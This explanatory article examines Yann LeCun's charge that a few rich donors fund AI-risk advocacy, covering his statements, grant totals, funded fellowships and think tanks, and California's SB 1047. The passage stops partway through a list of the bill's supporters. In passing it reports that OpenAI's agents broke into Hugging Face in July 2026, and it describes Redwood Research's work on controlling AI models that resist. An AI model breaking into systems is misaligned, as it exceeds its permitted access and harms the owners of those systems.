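# Yann LeCun's claim that a billionaire-funded "doomer lobby" drives AI safety

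## What has LeCun said about who pays for AI warnings?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They won it for deep learning, the method of training layered networks of artificial neurons that underlies today's AI. LeCun started Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, served as chief AI scientist at Meta (Facebook's parent company), and then left to found the company AMI Labs. Hinton and Bengio have come to fear that advanced AI could escape human control. LeCun thinks the fear is mistaken, and since 2023 he has also argued that some people pay to spread it and others stand to profit from it.

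The warnings concern existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause such a catastrophe. Many people who work on the problem have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to AI risk. Two fortunes matter most to the dispute. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives much of his money through a grant process called the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

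Much of the argument came to focus on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. According to VentureBeat, developers of AI models costing at least $100 million to train would have been liable for catastrophic harm if they had failed to take appropriate safety measures. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### The statements in order

LeCun's early explanations attributed fear of AI to a misunderstanding of how the technology works, not to money. In a post on 2 April 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, he wrote that the "only" reason people were hyperventilating about AI risk was the myth of the "hard take-off", the idea that a superintelligent system would doom humanity the minute someone switched it on. That June, Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* that LeCun had said much the same at a Meta event in Paris.

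Money came in on 29 October 2023, a few days before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, had written that nobody could refute the case for existential risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun turned the charge around. The people doing "massive corporate lobbying", he replied, were the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", meaning that they wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. (The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* puts OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever in Amodei's place, but the dated copy of the post has Amodei.)

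In LeCun's account, Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio played a smaller role. He wrote that their warnings gave ammunition to those lobbying against open research, and two days later he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business. LeCun mentioned no donors in the thread. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of it, according to DailyAI. Responding to a similar charge from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, Hinton said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

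That week, LeCun was inconsistent about whether the executives believed what they were saying. On 31 October he congratulated one big technology company, plainly Meta, on "not lying about AI existential risk". At about the same time he wrote of Hassabis, "I know that Demis, at least, is sincere in his claims". That remark appears in *Yann_LeCun_Tweets*, a collection of 406 posts that gmongaras put on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. In another post in the collection, from around the end of November, he called AI doomers the "useful idiots" of the proprietary AI industry. In December he joked, "Tired: military-industrial complex. Wired: national security-effective altruism complex." Nearly two years later David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune (2025).

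LeCun mentions rich donors in two posts that are harder to date. One is a list titled "The Doomer's Delusion", which Muffett copied in full in the blog post *It's nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. It is a parody in eleven steps, told partly in the doomers' own voice. They start from the belief that AI will probably kill everyone and conclude that a small number of companies must monopolise it, that AI systems need a remote kill switch, and that open-source AI must be eliminated. They set about scaring the public and found a "one-person institute" to look respectable. At step ten they collect "insane levels of funding from well-intentioned but clueless billionaires", whom LeCun describes as people who got too rich too quickly and should know better. Muffett's copy is undated. The list mentions kill switches and developers' liability, which were both contentious in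 the fight over SB 1047, so 2024 is a reasonable guess, but no more than that.

In the other post, LeCun responded to members of PauseAI, a campaign group, who had described months of panic and sleeplessness. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes him as saying that most frightened people give up, while some look for political remedies, a few of them radical. He said this "relatively small number of radicals" had ample funds from "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" and a major influence on policymakers and regulators. "That is why it has become necessary to oppose them," he wrote. The exchange took place before November 2024, when the second researcher in the article, François Chollet, left Google. This is the closest LeCun has come in writing to a full theory of how rich backers give a few activists a hold on government. As reported,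 he gave no names or amounts, and did not identify any law that the money had supposedly influenced.

LeCun attacked SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, but the posts that journalists quoted do not mention the donors. In June he asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", and he warned that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die", according to Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*. On 12 July he wrote that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI", in a post reproduced by Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*.

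Other people did look at who funded the bill's supporters that summer. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, one of the bill's best-known backers, has a Center for AI Safety that receives grants from Open Philanthropy. The same article quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying "EA just doing EA things" about a list of EA-linked organisations behind the bill, some of which had funding from Tallinn.

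In September more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign, and Hinton endorsed their letter. LeCun answered a day later, probably on 11 September. He wrote that the signatories had a "distorted view", which he attributed to "inexperience, naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and to an inflated idea of their employers' lead. VentureBeat quotes the post and reports nothing in it about funding. The omission is telling because the dispute was about a bill and who stood behind it, where an accusation about donors would have been most useful to him.

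LeCun has also explained Amodei's warnings without mentioning donors. While still at Meta, he wrote on Threads that Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he also attributed a superiority complex to leading technology companies in general, saying they thought nobody else was trustworthy enough to develop AI.

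By 2026 LeCun was speaking for his own company. In May he told people not to listen to chief executives about AI, because they gain from "propping up the power of the products they sell" (quoted in Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'*, 2026). He was responding to Amodei's forecast of job losses, so he was accusing chief executives of hype, and the accusation again did not involve philanthropy.

LeCun returned to effective altruism (EA) on 1 October in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and made clear that he meant EA, which he called "super toxic" and a "complete disaster". He said its followers inside the AI companies suffered from "paranoia" and made poor decisions as a result. He also discussed Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married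 to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. LeCun said Dario would like to look detached from Open Philanthropy but is "totally into it" and "completely deluded". Forlini notes that Amodei denies being an EA adherent.

This is the closest LeCun has come to identifying a funder. He brings up Open Philanthropy to show Amodei's beliefs and family ties, but does not describe a grant or say what one paid for. Eleven days later in Seoul, he returned to purely technical arguments. He told reporters that an AI takeover is science fiction because today's systems are not clever enough to control humanity and progress will come gradually (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

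LeCun does not name Moskovitz or Tallinn in the quoted parts of these posts and interviews. Neither name appears in nearly 300 posts from October to December 2023 in the Hugging Face collection. The phrase "doomer lobby" doesn't appear there either, so it should be read as a label for LeCun's view, not a quotation. The closest match is from autumn 2023, when he endorsed someone else's post about "the AI control lobby" with one word, "Exactly".

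### Donors and companies

LeCun makes two accusations that readers often conflate, though a person could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that philanthropists who fund AI warnings are sincere, frightened and badly informed, and get nothing for their money except the hope of averting a disaster. The second is that company executives, who may or may not believe their own warnings, want regulation because small competitors could not afford to comply with it.

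LeCun has encouraged the confusion. In "The Doomer's Delusion", the same imaginary schemers want a corporate monopoly at step two and take the billionaires' money at step ten. In the "useful idiots" post, he seems to connect the two by suggesting that believers raise the alarm in good faith and companies benefit. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal liquor sellers and the preachers who both gained from bans on Sunday drinking. The theory is coherent, but it needs evidence about both groups, and a philanthropist's grant is not evidence of what OpenAI wants from a regulator.

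The evidence that the major AI companies seek regulatory capture is mixed. Lovely found in August 2024 that none of them supported SB 1047, a bill they would have been expected to back if regulatory capture were their aim, though Anthropic became more favorable to it after amendments. The picture looked more like LeCun's by July 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that those with the most money and computing power were "lobbying hardest for regulation", and that a certification process would burden start-ups and open-source developers far more than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

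LeCun later told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone is bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This makes his accusation against the companies harder to sustain. It does not directly contradict what he wrote in 2023, since a company might accept terrible publicity in exchange for rules that keep rivals out. But self-interest becomes a weaker explanation for the companies' warnings the more those warnings hurt them.

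### What LeCun is defending, and what he stands to gain

Both accusations stem from LeCun's concern for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download, study and modify. He expects people to get nearly all their knowledge and culture from AI systems. If a few companies on the American West Coast and in China own those systems, he argues, they will control what everyone reads and hears, endangering democracy and cultural variety. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote in the October 2023 thread, as The Decoder quotes it. In *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, Tangermann reports LeCun's argument that openness is the only way to make AI reflect all of human knowledge.

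LeCun sees concentrated control of AI as the catastrophe to avoid, and safety rules as likely to lead to it. A company that must guarantee how its model behaves will hesitate to release it to strangers who can alter it. He does accept some regulation. On 1 November 2023 he wrote that "regulating product deployment is fine", and that it is necessary in applications such as driving assistance. He opposed regulating research and development, particularly through limits on computing power. This explains why SB 1047, which singled out models by the cost of training them, alarmed him so much.

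LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake in the matter. It gave away its Llama models, and The Decoder suggested that it hoped to make them a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Google did with Android on phones, and to earn money from services built on top. Meta publicly opposed SB 1047. In LeCun's defence, The Decoder noted that a scientist of his standing could pick his employer, and that he may have started Meta's open-source strategy. He also complained that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups while Meta got by.

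LeCun's interests now lie with AMI Labs. According to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, the company builds "world models" for industry. These systems are meant to learn how the physical world behaves, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on language models. LeCun has long held that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and his company's prospects now improve if investors agree. Fear that his competitors' products will soon lead to superintelligence also advertises those products. In May 2026 he proposed discounting the views of people with something to sell, a test that applies to him as well. This doesn't show that he is insincere, since he held these opinions long before he had the company.

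### Three claims

LeCun's view contains three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

The *funding claim* is that a few rich donors pay for much of the advocacy about AI risk. LeCun states this as fact without giving figures, but grant databases and advocacy groups' financial accounts could largely settle it. The claim is right if Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn supply a large share of the budgets of groups that draft bills, brief officials and campaign, and wrong if most of that money comes from governments, companies or many small donors. Shares matter more than totals, and grants for laboratory research should not count as lobbying money.

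The *influence claim* is that this money explains the movement's effect on laws and officials. It is much harder to establish, because one has to show that a decision would have gone differently without the grants. SB 1047 is the obvious case to examine. Good evidence for the claim would be legislators adopting text that donor-funded staff wrote, or officials changing their position after such staff contacted them. Evidence against it would be the donors' side spending heavily and losing, or voters and politicians wanting the same rules for their own reasons.

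The *belief claim* is that fear of AI catastrophe is unfounded and spreads because people pay for it. Whether the fear is unfounded depends on facts about AI, not on who funds the warnings, since a paid advocate can be right. Whether money spreads the fear can be investigated. That explanation is more plausible if worry is concentrated among people who live on the donors' grants, and less plausible if people with no such income reach the same conclusion, as Hinton did, or if public alarm follows accidents rather than campaigns.

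LeCun's own statements are hard to reconcile with this last claim. He describes donors as already "terrified" when they give, so something other than their money must have frightened them. He has also blamed the fear on the take-off myth, inexperience and feelings of superiority, none of which depends on billionaire funding. Donors' money could still have played a narrower role by spreading the fear from a small circle of convinced people to legislators and members of the public who would otherwise have mostly ignored it.

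## How much do these donors give, and what does it pay for?

Published estimates largely support LeCun's claim that few people supply the money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, lists eleven funders of AI safety and estimates that they gave roughly $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million of that, or nearly three-quarters. Together, Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about four-fifths.

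| Funder | Who is behind it | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | $60m | $350m |
| SFF | Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |

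Many of these figures are guesses from public information, and some dollars appear twice because one fund gives through another. Only very large errors would change the overall picture. More importantly, some of Coefficient's money comes from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), those donors provided more than $200 million of the over $1 billion it gave to all causes in 2025. The table also covers only philanthropy, so it leaves out spending on safety by AI companies and by governments, for instance at Britain's AI Security Institute.

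Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the organisation and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and asks other donors to correct Coefficient's blind spots. It says that some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures, and that many leading grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source. It also argues that policy groups do better with funders who match their politics and region. So Coefficient itself thinks that the source of a group's money affects how far officials will listen to it.

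The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, once depended heavily on this money and then lost it. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave the center $5.2 million in late 2022 and a final $1,866,559 a year later. Its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* describes the final payment as an "exit grant" to cover about one year of operations.

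### The four fortunes

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The biggest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI models in check even if they try to resist, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years.

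Other totals for 2025 differ because they count different things. The *Bulletin*'s $400 million counts public grants in two of Coefficient's funds. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile essay, counts nearly $490 million out of about $840 million in grants as "long-term and existential risk", a category that covers more than AI.

Tallinn gives much less, and his aims are more openly political. SFF has distributed $141 million since 2019, including $34.3 million in 2025, 86% of which went to AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*. Tallinn has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on the fund's public list. His stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres, committees with a veto, and off-switches. These are much closer to the programme LeCun parodied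 in "The Doomer's Delusion" than the work of the research laboratories at the top of Coefficient's list is.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the largest single gift. In 2021 he gave cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*. FLI, whose co-founders include Tegmark and Tallinn, started the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Buterin is a better example than Moskovitz of a rich donor behind a campaigning group, as opposed to a research group.

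The fourth donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His FTX Future Fund funded work on AI risk until the exchange collapsed in 2022, and he was later convicted of fraud. He may have helped the field grow, but his fund has paid for none of the advocacy since ChatGPT made AI a political subject.

### How the tallies reached a billion dollars

Critics most often quote a total that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, reached in stages.

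In December 2023 she wrote that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. Her Techdirt article, *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, drew on the funders' own websites and two public collections of grant data, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's donation list. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. She left out work on nearer-term problems such as privacy, disinformation and the labour market.

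A second summary of public data gave $883 million. Weiss-Blatt then pointed out that neither summary included FLI's $665 million, in a post on X preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. Adding it brings the first total to $1.165 billion and the second to $1.548 billion, which she rounded down to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. She doesn't explain in the post why the second summary was $383 million higher than the first. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that by November 2025 she was attributing more than $1 billion to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. David Sacks repeated that figure.

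The addition is correct, but it combines money that grantmakers paid out over about ten years with money that one organisation, FLI, received in a single year. Whatever FLI still holds has not paid for any advocacy. Buterin's gift makes up 57% of the lower total, which would fall below $1 billion without it. Weiss-Blatt also wrote in the Techdirt article that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of FLI's funds, which cannot be true because FLI had received $665 million from Buterin.

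These objections matter less as donations grow. Half a billion dollars since 2014 comes to around $50 million a year, and Coefficient now commits several times that amount in a busy month. Its commitments for 2025 and 2026 should together exceed $1.3 billion. Weiss-Blatt's figure of $1 billion is now less than a few donors have given, though it was always far more than they have spent on lobbying, because her totals include laboratory research.

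### One year of grants

Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave $157 million to research in 2025 through more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. If that is part of the $351 million Coefficient gave in AI grants in 2025, technical research received about 45% of the money and accounted for $111 million of the $183 million increase over 2024, so most of the growth paid for experiments on AI systems.

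For the other kinds of work, individual grants give a sense of scale.

- **Policy research:** The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards and on controlling access to computing power, got $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Epoch AI got $4.1 million over two years for research on trends, as recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*.
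- **Training and placement:** These grants were smaller. ERA received $2.3 million for two research fellowships and a conference (Longterm Wiki's *ERA* has the details). ARENA, which trains engineers for safety work, received $1.0 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. The London Initiative for Safe AI received $1.6 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*.
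- **Journalism:** Open Philanthropy is one of several funders of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries.
- **Advocacy:** This is the hardest to price. The grants to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and to Epoch were for "general support", which means that the recipient decides how to use them. A think tank can spend such a grant on a report or on briefing officials, and it can spend some of it on lobbying.

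Lobbying in the ordinary sense is probably a small part of Coefficient's giving, but nobody can tell from the grant titles how small, partly because of American tax law.

### Why a grant is seldom a lobbying payment

Donors to American charities can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Congress did not want this deduction to subsidise lobbying, so the law limits how much lobbying charities may do. A charity that opts for a fixed cap can spend at most $1 million a year on it. Private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying. A donor who wants to pay for more can give to a 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation, named after a section of the tax code, but gets no deduction.

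The tax code defines lobbying narrowly, as trying to influence specific legislation by approaching legislators or urging the public to do so. Nonpartisan research on a bill does not count, nor does helping the White House with an executive order, which is not legislation. A charity can also pay the salary of a fellow in a senator's office without reporting it as lobbying. Donors can therefore legally fund people who work beside the officials writing the rules while reporting almost no lobbying.

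### Congress, RAND and the newsrooms

Politico reported in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created". The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such fellows while they work for the government. Horizon fellows went to the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI. Others went to the Pentagon, the State Department and congressional committees.

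Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. In a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. The senators' offices mostly answered that senior staff supervised the fellows and that the senator made the decisions. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

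TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional fellows, as Horizon did. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. By that standard, Horizon's fellows had a conflict of interest regardless of their own beliefs about AI.

The think tanks depended on Open Philanthropy to very different degrees. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, including $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. CSET said it kept complete discretion over its research and recommendations. The much older RAND Corporation received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason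 Matheny, was free to decide how to spend both grants.

That same April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed several policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it, and asked the groups to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the plan was not yet final and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations.

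RAND also contributed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises a later Politico report. A letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee quotes that report as saying RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. The letter adds that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND's spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

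This is the strongest evidence that people on the donors' payroll helped write government policy, but it is weaker evidence that the money gave them that role. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House before the 2023 grants, so they already knew the people they were advising. Ben Buchanan joined that White House as an AI adviser under the 1970 law. In his defence, he said that he answered only to Biden and senior staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

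Donors have also paid for journalism. The Tarbell Center places fellows at Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian*, NBC News and other outlets and pays their salaries. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, SFF and FLI, according to Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell also gives grants for individual stories, which average more than $7,600 and go as high as $20,000, according to Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an openly hostile account. Both outlets believe that the money tilts coverage towards alarm. Showing this would require comparing the fellows' stories with those of their colleagues, because the payments alone are not proof. But it is fair to ask the same hard questions that newspapers would ask if an oil company's owners paid climate reporters' salaries.

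### The donors' shares in Anthropic

LeCun accuses both frightened donors and self-interested companies, but some of the donors have a stake in the companies, which makes the two accusations harder to keep apart. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names both him and Tallinn as early investors. FTX later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which it called a grant for safety work, not an investment. In 2023 one of its programme officers, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board, though he held no financial interest in the company.

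Moskovitz told Politico that any return on his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 he moved the stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer gains personally if Anthropic does well, but his charity would have more to give away.

Tallinn answered this criticism in an online discussion. He agreed it was fair to ask why someone afraid of AI invests in it, and said his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that Anthropic would have found other investors without him, because well-known founders have no trouble raising money. His giving rises with his wealth, and he thinks it is needed most if AI advances quickly. He admitted that the risk of seeming to endorse the company had made him hesitate. He also said that he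 can't easily sell such shares, which limits what he can give.

If Tallinn is right that Anthropic did not need him, his investment did little to speed up AI, but his shares still give him an interest in the company's success. But the speed limits and off-switches he prioritizes politically would probably make shares in any leading AI company less valuable. Licensing fits the suspicion of self-interest better. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing system and that it would entrench them. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that such rules would burden the richest companies and spare small ones building less dangerous systems. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June.

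### The money still to come

Much more money could follow as AI companies sell shares to the public. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). AI safety would get only part of that. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) estimates that shares already pledged to philanthropy would be worth well over $100 billion if the companies list above their latest valuations. In November, Jacobin reported that Anthropic had opened its share offering at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Coefficient is preparing for a wave of new donors but says it is unclear how much money will arrive, or when.

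New money would make LeCun's description of a few rich donors less accurate. The *Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient's share of the listed funding falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles. But much of the new money would come from people who got rich by building AI. Stan says this puts groups such as Redwood, which helped to investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, in an awkward position. Redwood relies on Coefficient's grants, and if Coefficient starts relying on AI fortunes, the budget for investigating AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

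## Did donors' money decide the fate of SB 1047 and later AI bills?

The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, helped write SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Newsom vetoed. This supports LeCun's claim of influence more strongly for the bill's origin than for its outcome. Separate evidence is needed to show that donors' money influenced access to the legislator, the drafting and the final decision.

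### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) describes the July 2024 version, which required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction or launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers also had to report safety incidents, undergo yearly audits, and certify to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. They could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm".

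The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Opponents called this a "kill switch" and said it would end open-source AI, because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener's amendments limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled.

Liability was also disputed. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that developers would be liable for major crimes that other people committed with their models. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who introduced the bill, replied to similar complaints from investors that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred after a developer had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to take steps against catastrophic risk. By his account, a careful company faced little risk of being sued. Critics answered that the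 standards were too vague for any company to know whether it had met them.

The best-documented case of an outside party getting SB 1047's text changed involves an AI company rather than a philanthropist. In August 2024 Wiener dropped the perjury penalty and the proposed new office, replaced the "reasonable assurance" required of developers with "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Several of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, had said in June that this kind of regulation was premature.

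### How the idea reached Wiener

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and sympathises with the AI safety movement, gives the supporters' account, mostly from anonymous sources. He quotes a *New York Times* report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of AI. Alexander adds that a former girlfriend explained AI risk to Wiener, using a pitch she had worked out in the car on the way, and heard months later that he had taken it to heart.

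Ball traces the connection further back, to housing. Wiener is a champion of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which wants cities to allow more building. Open Philanthropy was the movement's first institutional funder and had given it about $5 million by late 2023. Of that, $500,000 had gone to California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021. Ball concludes that Wiener was listening to effective altruists long before he took up AI. He may be right, but the grants paid for housing advocacy that Wiener already agreed with, and Ball offers no evidence that anyone used them to raise the subject of AI.

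Ball's better argument is that legislators wanted to act when ChatGPT made AI a political subject, but did not know how. They listened to the groups already working on AI policy, which came largely from effective altruism, because "they were the only ones who showed up". The newsletter From the New World, which also opposed the bill, says that academics and industry had seen little reason to lobby legislators before SB 1047.

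This is good evidence that donors had influence, at least in the form of access. They had paid people to think about AI policy full-time for years before most companies saw a need to. But this kind of advantage lasts only until opponents get involved, and in the summer of 2024 they became heavily involved.

### Who paid the sponsors?

SB 1047 had three sponsors. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that helps draft the bill and then campaigns for it.

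Only the Center for AI Safety has a clear link to the donors. Ball says it received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. The two grants described earlier account for about $7.1 million of that. He says the center and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted the bill "in all but name". The center also set up a separate lobbying group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, explained that policymakers, including Wiener, had been asking for help that required "more direct policy work".

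Open Philanthropy made its exit grant to the center, the main author of SB 1047, in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill. The funder had therefore arranged to end its support before the campaign began, which complicates the claim that a donor directed it. But the grant provided a year of funding, which probably helped keep the center running through most of the campaign.

The second sponsor, Encode Justice, is a youth organisation founded by teenagers to give young people a say on AI. The third, Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive nonprofit that wanted AI's benefits shared broadly. It contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster on which academics and others could train models without needing investors. According to Astral Codex Ten, somebody made a deal to combine this group's proposals with the safety provisions in one bill. Alexander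 jokes that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy". Ball, who was looking for effective altruist funding behind the sponsors, gives a figure for only one of the three, though it was the one behind the safety provisions.

Despite their difference in tone, Ball and Alexander both treat Hendrycks's center as the source of much of the bill's substance, and both report that Hendrycks had a stake in an AI company while he worked on the bill. Ball describes the company as a start-up that might have sold compliance services under the new law, and says Hendrycks announced that he would divest after Pirate Wires covered it. Alexander says Hendrycks gave up about $20 million in equity, and takes this as proof of his integrity. They disagree mainly about Wiener. Ball thinks a small, insular group captured the senator, while Alexander thinks good arguments persuaded him, and the grant record can't settle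 which of them is right.

LeCun's side has a solid point about drafting, because a charity that depended heavily on one couple's fortune supplied much of the text of a major bill. But outside groups routinely write bills in Sacramento, and a legislator who accepts a draft still has to find the votes.

### Supporters and opponents

The state Senate passed Wiener's SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024. The amended version later passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9.

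Much of the bill's support is hard to put down to grants:

- **Elon Musk** is far richer than Moskovitz or Tallinn, and his company xAI would have had to obey the law. Hendrycks advised xAI, and Alexander suspects that he deserves much of the credit for the endorsement, but that is personal influence.
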